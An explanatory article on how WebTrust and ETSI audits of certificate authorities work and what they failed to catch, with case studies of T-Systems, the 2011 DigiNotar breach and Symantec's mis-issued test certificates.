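# What WebTrust and ETSI audits of certificate authorities have caught and missed

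## Certificate authorities and how WebTrust and ETSI audits examine them

A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation whose digital signature binds a public key to a name, usually a website's domain name. Web browsers rely on these signatures to decide whether a server really belongs to, for example, the user's bank. Both companies and governments run CAs, and browser makers accept a CA only if an outside auditor examines it every year. Nearly all of these audits follow either WebTrust, which the accounting profession runs, or the European scheme, which is based on standards from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). CAs with valid audits have still lost control of their signing systems, and some have broken the issuing rules for years. Whether an auditor should have noticed depends on what the audit involves.

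### Certificates, chains and root programs

A certificate is a file that contains a domain name, a public key, a validity period and the authority's signature over all three. The website's owner keeps the matching private key secret on the server. When a browser connects, the server sends the certificate and uses a short calculation to prove that it holds the private key. Anyone can copy the certificate, but they cannot use the copy without the private key.

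To decide whether to accept the signature, the browser needs a key it already trusts, so browsers and operating systems ship with a list of root certificates. An authority normally keeps its root key offline and uses it only to sign a small number of intermediate certificates, then uses the intermediate keys for daily signing. In a typical three-certificate chain, the root signs the intermediate and the intermediate signs the website's certificate. The browser checks the signatures in the opposite direction until it reaches a root on its list.

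A browser will accept a certificate for a domain from any authority on its list, not only the one the website's owner chose. Apart from a few intermediates that are technically restricted to certain names, any trusted signing key can produce a valid certificate for any site. Someone who controls such a key and can also divert a visitor's traffic can show the visitor a false site without triggering a warning. A site's owner cannot remove this risk by choosing a careful authority. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, relied on this point when it opposed admitting DarkMatter, a security company from the United Arab Emirates, as a root authority. EFF wrote that admission would give the company "enormous power".

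The most important lists of trusted roots belong to Mozilla, Google, Apple and Microsoft. Each has a root program, the team that decides which roots its software trusts, and can later withdraw that trust, which is called distrust. The PKI Consortium's *Certificate Authority Audits and Browser Root Program Requirements*, an industry account from 2013, says that an authority can sell certificates only if browsers accept its roots, and that removal is "effectively a death sentence" for the business.

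Certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body founded in 2005. Its main product is the *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026), the minimum rules for issuing publicly trusted website certificates. The requirements reached version 2.2.6 in March 2026, and the Forum released a further amendment in September. Issuing a certificate that breaks these rules is mis-issuance, even if it harms no one. The main browsers also require Certificate Transparency (CT), a system of public, append-only logs of issued certificates.

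The CA/Browser Forum also decides which audits count. Its *Information for Auditors and Assessors* lists three kinds: WebTrust audits, ETSI audits, and audits against the international standard ISO 21188, which authorities rarely use. A government authority whose own law prescribes a different scheme may use that scheme if the browser agrees. According to the Forum's *Audit Criteria*, the scheme must also either cover the same requirements or have comparable criteria that the public can read.

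The root programs set the audit schedule. Mozilla's *CA/Audit Statements* requires, at least once a year, a period-of-time audit, which examines how controls worked over a stretch of time. The audit periods must follow one another without gaps from the day the authority generates the key until Mozilla's software no longer trusts the certificate. Within three months of the end of each period, the authority must file the result in the CCADB, the database where the root programs jointly record authorities, their certificates and their audits.

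### A WebTrust audit, step by step

American and Canadian accountants' institutes released the first version of the WebTrust criteria in July 2000. CPA Canada, the Canadian institute, now manages WebTrust alone. According to the PKI Consortium, the audits available before then let each authority define its own control objectives, so an authority could choose objectives that were easy to meet. WebTrust replaced these with a fixed list of criteria.

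A certificate authority hires and pays the accounting firm that audits it, as companies do in financial audits. The browser makers, who will rely on the result, are not party to the contract. The authority must choose a firm with a WebTrust licence from CPA Canada, and Mozilla checks the firm's name and country against CPA Canada's public list. The Baseline Requirements also require the auditor to be independent of the authority, employ people who know public-key systems, and carry at least one million US dollars of professional liability insurance.

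Next, management makes a written assertion that its controls met the criteria during the period, and the auditor gives an opinion on it. The report that CertiPath, an American authority, published for September 2024 to August 2025 shows the usual wording. It states that CertiPath maintained effective controls to provide reasonable assurance that its keys and certificates kept their integrity throughout their life, that requests for subordinate authorities' certificates were accurate, authenticated and approved, and that only authorised people could reach its systems. An older report for Entrust, another authority, states that management is responsible for the assertion and its fair presentation.

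The assertion covers controls, meaning procedures and safeguards, and does not claim that each certificate was correct. "Reasonable assurance" has a specific meaning in auditing. FRAS Canada's *What is the difference between reasonable and limited assurance?* compares the effort behind it to that of a financial statement audit, and contrasts it with "limited" assurance, which can range from just below that level to barely more than nothing. A WebTrust opinion therefore provides the stronger kind of assurance that accountants offer, but it is not a guarantee.

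A list of certificates defines the audit's scope. Mozilla wants each one identified by its SHA-256 fingerprint, a short code that anyone can compute from the certificate and that changes if the certificate does. The fingerprints must be in capital letters, without colons, and in searchable text rather than an image, because software has to match those in the letter with those in the CCADB. The list must cover the root and every intermediate under it that could issue a working website or email certificate. An intermediate created after the last audit must appear in the next report. Mozilla also expects the auditor to list the authority's facilities by state or province and to record whether anyone visited each one in person.

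The auditor then turns to the criteria. The general WebTrust criteria cover seven areas, including disclosure of business practices, physical and other security, the handling of the authority's own keys, and the issuing and revoking of certificates. Separate sets cover website certificates, network security, email certificates and code signing. The newest versions in CPA Canada's undated list, *Principles and criteria and practitioner guidance*, are 2.2.2 for the general criteria, 2.8 for website certificates, 1.7 for network security and 3.7 for code signing. Some of these may be out of date, since the WebTrust side expected new versions for website, email and code-signing certificates in spring 2026, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *2026-03-11 Minutes of the Forum F2F Meeting 67* (2026).

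To find out whether a control worked all year, the auditor reads policies, questions staff, watches procedures and inspects records. A large authority produces too many records to read in full, so the auditor draws samples. Even the browser makers, who by 2026 had relied on these audits for two decades, know little about how large the samples are or how auditors choose them. In March 2026 the group that steers the CCADB was about to require audit statements to disclose their sampling methods, for periods starting after 15 January 2027. Tim Crawford, an auditor at the firm BDO, objected at the Forum's meeting. He argued that authorities differ too much in what there is to sample, that confirming the full population of records would not be achievable, and that audits of American companies' financial controls contain no statistical samples either. Amazon's representative worried that some of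 the information was commercially sensitive, and asked for a presentation on how auditors pick their populations. The steering group took the requirement out of the coming policy update until it could be better defined. Microsoft's representative explained that the aim had been to understand the audit process.

The audit ends in one of four kinds of opinion. An unqualified opinion names no exceptions, while a qualified opinion names one or more in a paragraph that usually begins with "except for". An adverse opinion means the auditor found the controls ineffective, and a disclaimer means the auditor could not form an opinion. After a qualified opinion, an authority may commission a point-in-time audit, which examines its state on a single day, to show that it has fixed the problem. Mozilla accepts this as evidence of the fix but still wants the next full period audited.

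After an audit, CPA Canada hosts the report, which is linked from a seal on the authority's website. In October 2024, CPA Canada (2024) told the Forum that it would make only reports with seals public, and that both unqualified and qualified reports could have seals. An adverse opinion would therefore not appear on CPA Canada's site, although the authority must still file its audit in the CCADB.

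The public part of an audit report is short and consists of the opinion, the assertion and the list of certificates. In a longer document, the Detailed Controls Report, the authority describes its system and the auditor lists each control and explains how the audit team tested it. In March 2026, Apple proposed that authorities have this report ready and hand it over within 30 days of a request. It did not propose publishing these reports or collecting them routinely.

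### An ETSI audit, step by step

ETSI writes the standards but does not conduct audits. Each country has a national accreditation body, such as DAkkS in Germany, which accredits the organisations that do the auditing. These are called conformity assessment bodies, and one example is TÜViT in Essen. They certify certificate authorities, which ETSI calls trust service providers. The authority hires and pays the assessment body, just as it would an accountant, but here a public body supervises the auditor. Clemens Wanko (2020), an auditor at TÜV Austria, wrote that an assessment body keeps its accreditation only if it proves itself to the accreditation body in a yearly audit.

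ETSI has separate standards for auditors and certificate authorities. *Electronic Signatures and Infrastructures (ESI); Trust Service Provider Conformity Assessment* (2020), or EN 319 403-1, sets out how an assessment body must work. It builds on ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for organisations that certify products and services. EN 319 401 sets general security and management rules for all trust service providers. EN 319 411-1 adds rules for issuing certificates, and EN 319 411-2 adds rules for "qualified" certificates, which have a special status in EU law.

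The current version of EN 319 403-1 is V2.3.1, from June 2020. EN 319 401 reached V3.2.1 with ETSI's *Electronic Signatures and Trust Infrastructures (ESI)* (2026), and ETSI (2025) lists V2.6.1 as the current version of EN 319 411-2. An authority's latest audit may have used an older version. Matthias Wiedenhorst, who represents the European assessment bodies at the Forum, explained in March 2026 that a body needs new accreditation before it can audit against a new version. Where EU law names a particular version, the body must use it even if ETSI has since replaced it.

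Once the contract is in place, the authority sends the assessment body its policies and a description of its services, sites and subcontractors. In stage 1 of the audit, the auditors mostly review these documents and the authority's analysis of its own risks, then write a report that lists any areas of concern. The authority sees these concerns before anyone arrives on site, and the assessment body must consider how much time the authority needs to resolve them when it sets the date of stage 2.

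Stage 2 always takes place on the authority's premises. The auditors check whether the authority follows its own policies and whether those policies meet the standards. They gather evidence on procedures, network protection, physical security, and the cryptographic modules that hold the keys. If the authority withholds some records as too sensitive, the auditors must judge whether they can audit effectively with the rest. If they can't, they must insist on better access before they go ahead. Before leaving, they meet management and indicate whether the authority conforms.

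A failure to meet a requirement is called a non-conformity. The authority answers each one with a corrective action plan, and has three months to fix the minor ones, or six if it can show that the fix is complicated. A reviewer who took no part in the audit checks the file. The final decision is either certified or not certified. EN 319 403-1 allows up to two years between full audits and recommends a lighter surveillance audit in between, but browsers require publicly trusted authorities to have a full audit every year.

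The assessment body publishes the certificate and writes a separate summary for the browsers, called the audit attestation letter. In October 2018, Fiedler, Bouchet and Wanko (2018) told the Forum that assessment bodies issued this letter only after a positive audit and that it contained no details of non-conformities. A new template for the letter, version 3.5, came into use in March 2026.

A dispute from the same month shows how these steps fit together. T-Systems, a German authority, had incorrectly encoded the field that declares a qualified certificate's type in every qualified website certificate it had issued since January 2018. TÜViT had audited T-Systems early that year and had not noticed the error. Ryan Sleevi (2018) complained about TÜViT on Mozilla's public policy list in *Questions regarding the qualifications and competency of TUVIT*. Sleevi worked on Google's Chrome browser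 but wrote in a personal capacity.

TÜViT said its auditors had checked the field by eye and seen the right identifier, but had not realised that the structure meant to enclose it was missing. It rated the error a minor non-conformity because nobody had shown how an attacker could exploit it and the Baseline Requirements did not call for that field. This rating gave T-Systems three months to resolve it. T-Systems also missed the Baseline Requirements' much shorter deadline for revoking faulty certificates, which TÜViT rated as a second minor non-conformity with a further three-month limit. T-Systems stayed certified throughout. TÜViT did not have to publish any of this, and Wiedenhorst, who headed its certification of trust services, cited the confidentiality clause of ISO/IEC 17065.

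Wayne Thayer of Mozilla called the first argument "incredibly dangerous", because it would let an authority and its auditor set aside any rule whose breach seemed harmless to them. On confidentiality, he noted that other European auditors had begun to disclose their findings, and Wiedenhorst then accepted that TÜViT could disclose its own with the client's consent. Sleevi wanted root programs to refuse TÜViT's audits for one to three years. Nick Pope, vice-chair of the ETSI committee responsible for the standards, thought this was disproportionate and asked the browser makers for a list of requirements that would apply to all European auditors.

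TÜViT had a fair case that the coding error was harmless. Its treatment of the missed revocation deadline is harder to defend, because it responded to the breach by granting a longer deadline, which left the browser's deadline with little force. The outcome was still consistent with the scheme, which counts an authority as conforming if it is repairing its faults on schedule.

### What each scheme assures

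A WebTrust auditor gives an opinion about a past period, whereas an ETSI assessment body certifies that a service conforms. This certification remains valid as long as the authority keeps to its terms. The ETSI approach follows from ISO/IEC 17065, which manufacturers also use for certified products, where someone tests the product and then checks at intervals that it has not changed.

In October 2017, a contributor to Mozilla's list argued that an ETSI certificate meant an authority "is" or "will be" conforming, while a WebTrust report meant that management had told the truth when it said the authority "was" conforming. The contributor said the WebTrust report gave no assurance about the present, or that management had disclosed everything relevant. Dimitris Zacharopoulos of HARICA, a Greek authority, disputed this a year later. He pointed out that the text behind the WebTrust seal also refers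 to principles that "are being followed", so anyone who looks at the seal in the months after an audit will take it as a statement about the present. Sleevi replied that Zacharopoulos had misunderstood what WebTrust audits are. Zacharopoulos was surely right about how people read a seal, but the audit opinion behind it covers only the dates it states.

One clear advantage of the European design is that EN 319 403-1 requires an authority to tell its assessment body about security-relevant changes before making them. A major change to the authority's systems or business processes triggers a full new assessment. A WebTrust auditor may not hear of such a change until the year is over. But the European scheme depends on the authority to report changes. T-Systems corrected its faulty field on 5 October 2018 and, by Sleevi's account, informed TÜViT only on 16 October, the day after his complaint.

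The schemes also differ in how much they reveal about an authority that mostly complies. A WebTrust auditor who finds a significant failure has to describe it in a qualified opinion, which root programs and competitors can read. Under the 2018 ETSI scheme, the same failure could go into a confidential corrective action plan. An authority with ten minor non-conformities could therefore give browsers much the same letter as an authority with none. This is probably the most important difference for a root program following an authority's record over several years, and it is one of the things browsers later pushed to change.

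### The dispute over looking back

Browser makers want to know what an authority did during the whole year, which raised the question of whether ETSI audits examined past conduct. The 2017 contributor thought they resembled a point-in-time assessment. But a year later, Fiedler and colleagues told the Forum that ETSI audits "always cover the period since the previous audit" and that only a brand-new authority gets what amounts to a point-in-time audit.

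The argument continued on Mozilla's list in November 2018. The European side cited clause 7.9 of the auditing standard, which requires the auditor to examine records of past operation, and said a revision would spell this duty out. A critic answered that an assessment body could fulfil the duty by examining a single record or certificate, or even by looking at no certificates and confirming that the authority's policy committee had met to review the policies. The critic accepted that a well-behaved body would not work this way, but asked where the scheme forbade it. The European side also planned to make the companion specification TS 119 403-2 binding, which would add rules for auditing publicly trusted authorities, but the critic doubted that this alone would help.

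The revision appeared in 2020. Clause 7.9 of ETSI's standard now requires the auditor to examine "a sample of records" from the period since the previous audit. It sets no minimum sample size and does not require the sample to include certificates. The full audit report must describe the sampling method, but that report goes to the authority, not the public. The critic's objection to the rules therefore still stands, but it remains unproven that audits are this thin in practice, since the critic named no assessment body that had conducted one.

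The same critic conceded that some WebTrust auditors met neither the letter nor the spirit of their scheme. After the retreat over sampling in March 2026, outside readers of a public WebTrust report are no better able to tell how many records the auditor examined.

### What an auditor under either scheme does not establish

These audits inspect only a sample of an authority's certificates, so they cannot show that every certificate is correct, and a single false certificate for a bank or an email provider is enough for an attack. If a fraction *p* of the certificates is faulty and the auditor inspects *n* at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one faulty certificate is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one certificate in 10,000 is faulty, a sample of 100 has about a 1% chance of including one, and the auditor would need to inspect roughly 30,000 to raise the chance to 95%.

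The T-Systems error is at the other extreme. Because *p* was 1, a sample of one was sufficient, and the auditors failed because they misread what they examined. Earlier faults at the same authority are harder to assess. T-Systems had itself found ten certificates with internet addresses in the wrong field and four with country codes that do not exist. Jakob Bohm, another participant in the thread, observed that nobody could say whether a sample should have caught such faults without knowing how many certificates T-Systems had issued in total. Sleevi asked whether the auditor or T-Systems had chosen the sample, which matters because an authority that chooses its own sample can leave out the records that would embarrass it.

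A clean audit also gives little assurance about the months after it. Sleevi, despite his criticism of TÜViT, acknowledged that an authority can start mis-issuing certificates as soon as the auditor leaves. Auditors have limited means of discovering what management hides. A WebTrust auditor works from an assertion and evidence that the authority supplies, and an ETSI auditor works from documents and records to which the authority grants access. Both can spot inconsistencies and refuse to sign, but neither has the powers of a police investigator. The criteria do not cover the owner's intentions, so the objection to DarkMatter had to come from a campaign group and concerned the company's conduct elsewhere.

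An auditor can establish that an authority restricts access to its signing systems, separates its networks, keeps logs and has somebody review them. These controls make a break-in less likely, but finding out whether one has already happened takes forensic work, in which an investigator copies disks and searches them for traces. An intruder with stolen administrator credentials looks like an administrator in the logs, and one who can delete log entries may not appear in them at all. EN 319 403-1 mentions even penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system to find its weak points, only as an example of the knowledge that an outside expert might bring to the audit team.

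## DigiNotar, 2011: a certified authority taken over by an intruder

In the summer of 2011 an intruder gained administrator rights on every signing server at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates. DigiNotar held a valid ETSI certificate the whole time. Dutch notaries had started the company in 1998, and by 2011 it belonged to Vasco, an American security firm. It sold website certificates, qualified certificates (which give an electronic signature the legal force of a handwritten one) and certificates for PKIoverheid, the Dutch state's scheme for secure communication with and between public bodies.

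Most of the evidence comes from Fox-IT, a Dutch security company that DigiNotar called in on 30 August 2011. Fox-IT reported its initial findings within a week in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011). It gave the full account a year later in *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), after copying the disks of 265 systems.

### From a web server to the signing keys

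DigiNotar's network had 24 internal segments separated by firewalls, but the firewall rules contained many exceptions for traffic between segments. The eight servers that ran the company's certificate authorities were in a physically secure room and had their own segment, Secure-net, which nobody could reach directly from the internet. The signing keys were in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request and is designed to prevent anyone from extracting the key.

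The intruder got in on 17 June through the public web servers, which ran outdated and unpatched software, and left scripts there that worked as simple file managers. By 29 June the intruder had taken over machines in the office segment. On 1 July the intruder reached Secure-net by tunnelling connections through the compromised machines. The tunnels carried Remote Desktop sessions, so the intruder could see a signing server's screen and operate the server remotely.

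An intruder who reached Secure-net faced few further barriers. Prins found that all the signing servers belonged to a single Windows domain, a group of machines that share accounts, so one administrator's name and password gave access to all of them. The password was weak enough for a program to find by trying combinations. None of the servers that Fox-IT examined had antivirus software, which normally detects some of the common tools the intruder used. An intrusion prevention system was running, but it failed to block some of the attacks on the web servers, and Prins could not yet explain why.

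The intruder first tried to create certificates on 2 July but did not succeed until 10 July. Fox-IT eventually identified 531 certificates, which used 53 different names, including Google, Facebook, Skype, the CIA and the British and Israeli foreign intelligence services. Names such as "VeriSign Root CA" appeared on 187 of them, but Prins believed that these were ordinary certificates that could not sign others.

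### Detection and silence

DigiNotar had an automatic test that compared the certificates it had issued with its administrative records, but the test had stopped working. When it resumed on 19 July, it showed a mismatch, and staff found and revoked 128 false certificates. They found 129 more the next day and revoked another 75 on 27 July, bringing the total to 332 of the 531 false certificates.

Also on 27 July, the security firm that carried out DigiNotar's regular penetration tests reported that the intruder had held administrator rights on the public web servers and on two of the signing servers. Fox-IT later found that the intruder had taken all eight signing servers. The next day, 28 July, DigiNotar saw evidence that computers in Iran had been checking the status of false certificates. Even so, at the end of the month it believed it had contained the incident.

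DigiNotar did not tell its auditor or the Dutch government about the intrusion, although its contract with the state required it to report such incidents. *Evaluatie PKI* (IJzinga and Vlug, 2012), a study that two ministries commissioned from the consultancy Logica, found that DigiNotar had assumed the damage was limited to its own-brand website certificates. IJzinga and Vlug could not interview the people responsible, and they did not establish why the company kept quiet.

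One of the certificates missed in the July clean-up was for *.google.com, which made it valid for every Google subdomain. Its serial number was not in DigiNotar's records, so searching them could not have revealed it. Use of the certificate rose sharply on 4 August. Someone was diverting Iranian users of Google to an impostor site, most likely by planting false addresses in DNS servers. Browsers that checked the certificate's status with DigiNotar would normally have received the answer "good", because that was the standard reply for a serial number with no record.

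Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that browsers had made such requests from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Most of the addresses sampled from the rest were relays that people use to hide their location. The figure is a rough guide to the number of victims, since many people can share one address and some older browsers never sent these requests. According to Prins, the attackers could have captured e-mail, as well as login cookies that would let them into a mailbox later without a password.

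Google's Chrome browser made an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites, and a user in Iran discovered the false certificate when this check produced a warning, which he or she posted on a Google support forum on 28 August. The news reached DigiNotar a day later through the German and Dutch government computer emergency teams, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate that evening, seven weeks after the intruder made it. If the attackers had chosen a site for which Chrome had no such check, the deception could well have lasted longer.

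On 2 September Fox-IT established that the intruder had also reached the server that issued qualified and government certificates. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar the next day and began running the company. Most browser makers that still trusted DigiNotar then stopped. The telecoms regulator ended DigiNotar's registration on 14 September, and a court in Haarlem declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

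The Dutch state had trouble doing without DigiNotar. The Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie, the justice inspectorate, found that the affair occupied the national crisis organisation for two weeks. Ministers told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the bar association had gone back to exchanging paper documents with the courts. Microsoft agreed to delay the update that would make its software reject DigiNotar's certificates, but only in the Netherlands and only for a week. Logius, the agency that manages PKIoverheid, had planned to disconnect DigiNotar immediately but dropped the plan when it saw how many public services would stop.

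### Why nobody could establish what DigiNotar had signed

The software on each signing server kept its log on the same server, so the intruder, who had administrator rights, could edit it. Fox-IT found evidence of tampering and of deleted database records. The log entries may therefore hint at what happened, but a missing entry doesn't show that an event didn't occur.

Other records might at least have shown the extent of the damage. To sign anything, the intruder needed a private key that was active in the hardware module, and staff activated keys with smartcards. A reliable register of smartcard use would have shown which keys were inactive during the intrusion and therefore safe. DigiNotar could not produce one, and could say only that one card, for an authority that served card payments in shops, had reportedly stayed in a vault. On some servers, the log showed the software signing its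 regular lists of revoked certificates, which required an active key.

Comparing certificates with customer records would not have settled the matter either. Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought it possible that the software could produce a false certificate with the same serial number and dates as a genuine one, differing only in the public key and its identifier. From 1 September, DigiNotar's status server returned "revoked" for every serial number not on a list of known certificates. This disabled unrecorded certificates, like the one for Google, in browsers that checked the server, but a false certificate that reused a genuine serial number would have passed the check.

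The doubt extended to DigiNotar's qualified certificates. On the server that issued them, Fox-IT found two serial numbers that matched no known certificate. DigiNotar's bankruptcy trustee, who challenged the regulator's decision in court, argued that the server's logs were intact and that the numbers probably had an innocent cause. The district court, Rechtbank Rotterdam (2013), said the intruder could have restored a copy of the logs from before the break-in. The trustee also submitted a second investigation, by the detective agency Hoffmann, but it could not rule out false qualified certificates either.

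An auditor who arrived in September 2011 would have faced the same difficulty. A larger sample does not help when an intruder may have rewritten the records. The court thought secure central logging, which copies each machine's log to a protected place elsewhere, could have prevented the uncertainty. Without it, the only safe course was to treat every certificate from these servers as suspect. DigiNotar's qualified and government certificates became invalid on 28 September, and most of the others on 1 November. Certificate Transparency, which keeps its logs outside an authority's own servers, came later.

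### Who certified DigiNotar, and for what

According to the Rotterdam District Court, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) assessed DigiNotar against ETSI TS 101 456, a forerunner of today's EN 319 411-2, and issued it certificate ETSI 10-0020 under the Dutch TTP.NL scheme on 1 November 2010. The certificate was valid for three years. The audit had taken place in October 2010, eight months before the break-in.

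*De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (Dirkx, 2012), an inquiry by the central government's audit service, dated the last audit report on DigiNotar to March 2011. Under the Dutch arrangement, a certifier carried out a full examination once every three years and looked at selected areas in the years between.

The standard covered only some of the certificates DigiNotar sold, and DigiNotar's statement of its own practices (DigiNotar, 2007) gives its title as "Policy requirements for certification authorities issuing qualified certificates". The false Google certificate was an ordinary website certificate, a kind that Dutch law did not regulate and the state left to the browser makers. This gap does little to explain why the audit missed the weaknesses, because DigiNotar used the same infrastructure, procedures and staff for both kinds of certificate. The server for qualified certificates was in the same Windows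 domain as the rest, so an auditor who asked how DigiNotar protected it was also asking about the intruder's route in.

PwC's report on its October 2010 audit is confidential. Even officials with access to it could not tell whether the auditors had approved the measures that Fox-IT later found weak. IJzinga and Vlug explained that these reports listed only deviations from the standard. If a report did not mention firewalls, the auditors might have tested them and been satisfied, or they might not have checked them at all.

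PwC learned of the break-in at the end of August, when its staff were at DigiNotar for other audit work. PwC wanted to investigate, but Fox-IT had just started doing so. PwC withdrew DigiNotar's right to use its ETSI certificate on 21 September, more than two weeks after the Dutch government stopped trusting the company. It gave DigiNotar's bankruptcy the day before as the reason.

### How the Dutch government judged the supervision

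OPTA, the telecoms authority, regulated qualified certificates. Until January 2011 it had 0.3 of a full-time post for the task. Dutch law presumed that a certificate authority met the legal requirements if a recognised assessor had certified it, and OPTA relied on that presumption. It asked for audit reports once a year, around August, and had not yet asked for the March 2011 report when the crisis broke. Logius had received the reports from the last certification audit and saw no reason to act.

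Dirkx concluded that every government body involved had trusted the auditor. The directorate responsible for PKIoverheid had assumed that DigiNotar kept its certificate systems separate, an assumption that a visit might have disproved. Dirkx also questioned why audits of certificate authorities were never unannounced, and noted that the supervisors had not agreed on how many deviations were too many.

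IJzinga and Vlug held DigiNotar's management primarily responsible and found no single point at which the system had failed. They still judged that the system of supervision could not justify the trust people placed in it. In practice, authorities did not lose their certificates over deviations, and at least one authority had taken several years to configure an important component properly. They suggested that the supervisors, rather than the certificate authorities, might commission the audits.

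The interior ministry accepted much of this. In its *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2012), it told parliament that a list of deviations was no longer sufficient and that auditors must pay more attention to "IT reality" alongside management systems. OPTA would start checking authorities' systems on site. The minister rejected a complete government takeover of the audits, saying it would threaten the scarce expertise in Dutch companies. A duty to report incidents followed in the official gazette, the Staatsblad (2013).

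The Dutch Safety Board, which investigates accidents and disasters, focused its *Investigation Diginotar* on the customer side, examining how public bodies protect their digital communication with citizens. When the full report came out in June 2012, the trade publication Computable reported its finding that senior administrators were far too remote from digital security to direct it. The criticism is fair, since the state did not know how many DigiNotar certificates each of its departments used, but it does not settle whether the auditor should have caught the weaknesses.

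### The defence that PwC audited a management system

PwC has a reasonable defence, because the Dutch accreditation council had chosen to treat these assessments as audits of management systems. In such an audit, the assessor reviews policy, processes and internal checks to judge whether management has the business under control. An IT audit also tests how the machines are set up. The council reviewed PwC's accreditation during the crisis and left it in place.

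According to IJzinga and Vlug, the standard TS 101 456 did not require regular penetration tests, and most of its security requirements were abstract. It recommended firewalls and gave intrusion detection as an example. The Dutch scheme also suggested how many days each audit should take, which some auditors took as confirmation that they were not expected to go as deep as an IT audit. An audit in October 2010 also could not have detected an intruder who arrived the following June. Software that was up to date in the autumn may have been out of date by the summer, and somebody may have changed the password after the audit.

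The defence is much weaker for the single Windows domain and the missing central log. These were features of the network's design, and they were apparently there when the auditors came, since the trustee pointed out that the audits had never objected to either. In its *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar* (2012), the regulator OPTA answered that a measure does not meet the standard merely because an audit fails to criticise it. OPTA added that it would have found DigiNotar's systems inadequately secured even without the break-in.

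The Rechtbank Rotterdam agreed with OPTA that the single domain breached clause 7.4.6(d) of TS 101 456, which restricts access to people who need it for their work. The standard was specific enough to catch the flaw that mattered most. An assessor could have found it without attacking DigiNotar, by asking which accounts could log in to the server for qualified certificates and whether the people who ran that server could alter its logs. A management-system audit is supposed to cover such questions of access and responsibility. PwC may have asked them and accepted a poor answer, or been misled by the 24 segments and the secure room, but the public evidence does not show which.

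There may also have been an earlier warning. After the affair became public, the security company F-Secure reported signs that someone had broken into DigiNotar's website in May 2009. Prins had not yet investigated this in detail, but assumed that the traces were copied from an earlier web server to a new one in August 2011. If F-Secure's date is right, the traces were probably on the public site during the October 2010 audit.

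More technical testing might not have saved DigiNotar. The company already had a firm running regular penetration tests, but its public web servers were still running unpatched software when the intruder broke in.

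## Symantec, 2009 to 2018: repeated mis-issuance under qualified and clean audits

Symantec, an American security company, had a far larger certificate business than DigiNotar. For years its own staff and partners, rather than an intruder, issued certificates without the required checks, while accounting firms audited Symantec and the partners. Symantec bought the business from VeriSign in August 2010 and sold certificates under several brands, including VeriSign, Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL. According to the Chrome team's proposal of March 2017, more than 30% of all valid certificates in January 2015 came from Symantec.

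Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* lists the incidents with Symantec's answers, and Symantec confirmed the facts in it. Gervase Markham, who handled the case for Mozilla, ranked the incidents by severity in *Symantec Conclusions and Next Steps* (Markham, 2017). He rated six as major: test certificates that Symantec's staff made, mis-issuance by a Korean partner called CrossCert, three failures to control or audit partners, and a cross-signature that made browsers trust the US government's certificate network. The minor ones include slips Symantec reported itself, such as five certificates it signed with SHA-1 in January 2016, when the rules no longer allowed that hash function.

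### The test certificates

Starting in 2009, Symantec's staff made test certificates for domains that the company did not own or control. Some quality-assurance staff could use old tools to request certificates without the validation team's review. Validation staff also skipped steps when the request came from a colleague. According to Mozilla, Symantec's personnel had access to the private keys, so a dishonest employee could have used such a certificate to impersonate the site it named.

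The practice came to light in September 2015, when Google notified Symantec of a false certificate for google.com. Symantec investigated and admitted issuing 23 test certificates affecting five organisations, including Google and the browser maker Opera. Google's staff then searched the Certificate Transparency logs and found several more questionable certificates within minutes (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). After a second search, Symantec announced on 12 October that it had found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

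The 2,458 certificates for unregistered domains were the less serious group, since an unregistered domain has no visitors to deceive and the Baseline Requirements had allowed such certificates until April 2014. Sleevi was troubled that Symantec could not establish the extent of the problem even after a warning and an internal audit. Symantec dismissed three employees, but in March 2016 it discovered six more test certificates.

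KPMG, Symantec's auditor, included the test certificates in its opinions for December 2014 to November 2015. By then, Google had exposed the practice of issuing them, which was in its seventh year. Mozilla's list mentions no earlier audit that found it.

Google responded with two demands that went beyond an ordinary WebTrust audit. From 1 June 2016, Symantec had to log every certificate it issued, or Chrome might show warnings. It also had to commission a security audit to check specific claims, including that employees could not have used the test tool to obtain certificates whose private keys they controlled, and that nobody could easily tamper with its audit logs.

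### What KPMG reported, and who acted on it

The 2014–2015 opinions were qualified. Besides the test certificates, they listed employees who could issue certificates without authorisation, unreviewed system logs, missing physical security records, and overdue background checks on trusted staff. Mozilla asked Symantec when each problem had begun and ended, and Symantec supplied the dates in April 2017.

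| Finding | Began | Discovered | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test certificates for registered domains | January 2009 | September 2015, by an outsider | March 2016 |
| Test certificates for unregistered domains | April 2009 | October 2015 | March 2016 |
| Unauthorised staff able to issue | Not stated; the test tool dates from 2006 | September 2015 | June 2016 |
| Physical security records not kept for seven years | September 2015 | January 2016 | January 2016 |
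| Application and system logs not reviewed | September 2015 | January 2016 | January 2016 |
| Background checks not renewed after five years | October 2015 | February 2016 | June 2016 |

The last three problems surfaced in early 2016, after the audited year had ended but probably while its audit was still under way. In an earlier version of its list, Mozilla asked how management's assertion for that year could include problems it had apparently discovered only afterwards, and whether an authority may rewrite its assertion during an audit. Symantec did not say who found the problems. Most likely the auditors did, in which case they caught three lapses within a few months of their start. These lapses were in record-keeping and staff procedure, which auditors are good at checking. The misuse of the test tool had gone on much longer and was far more dangerous.

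KPMG also reported a serious weakness in GeoRoot, a program in which Symantec gave selected customers intermediate certificates to run on their own premises. In the year to November 2015, these customers were Intel, Aetna, UniCredit, Google and Apple. Symantec had no audit report for two of them, and a third had used an audit scheme that the rules did not permit. KPMG added that Symantec had not reviewed these partners' compliance itself. KPMG had already qualified its GeoTrust opinion for the previous year because partner audits were missing.

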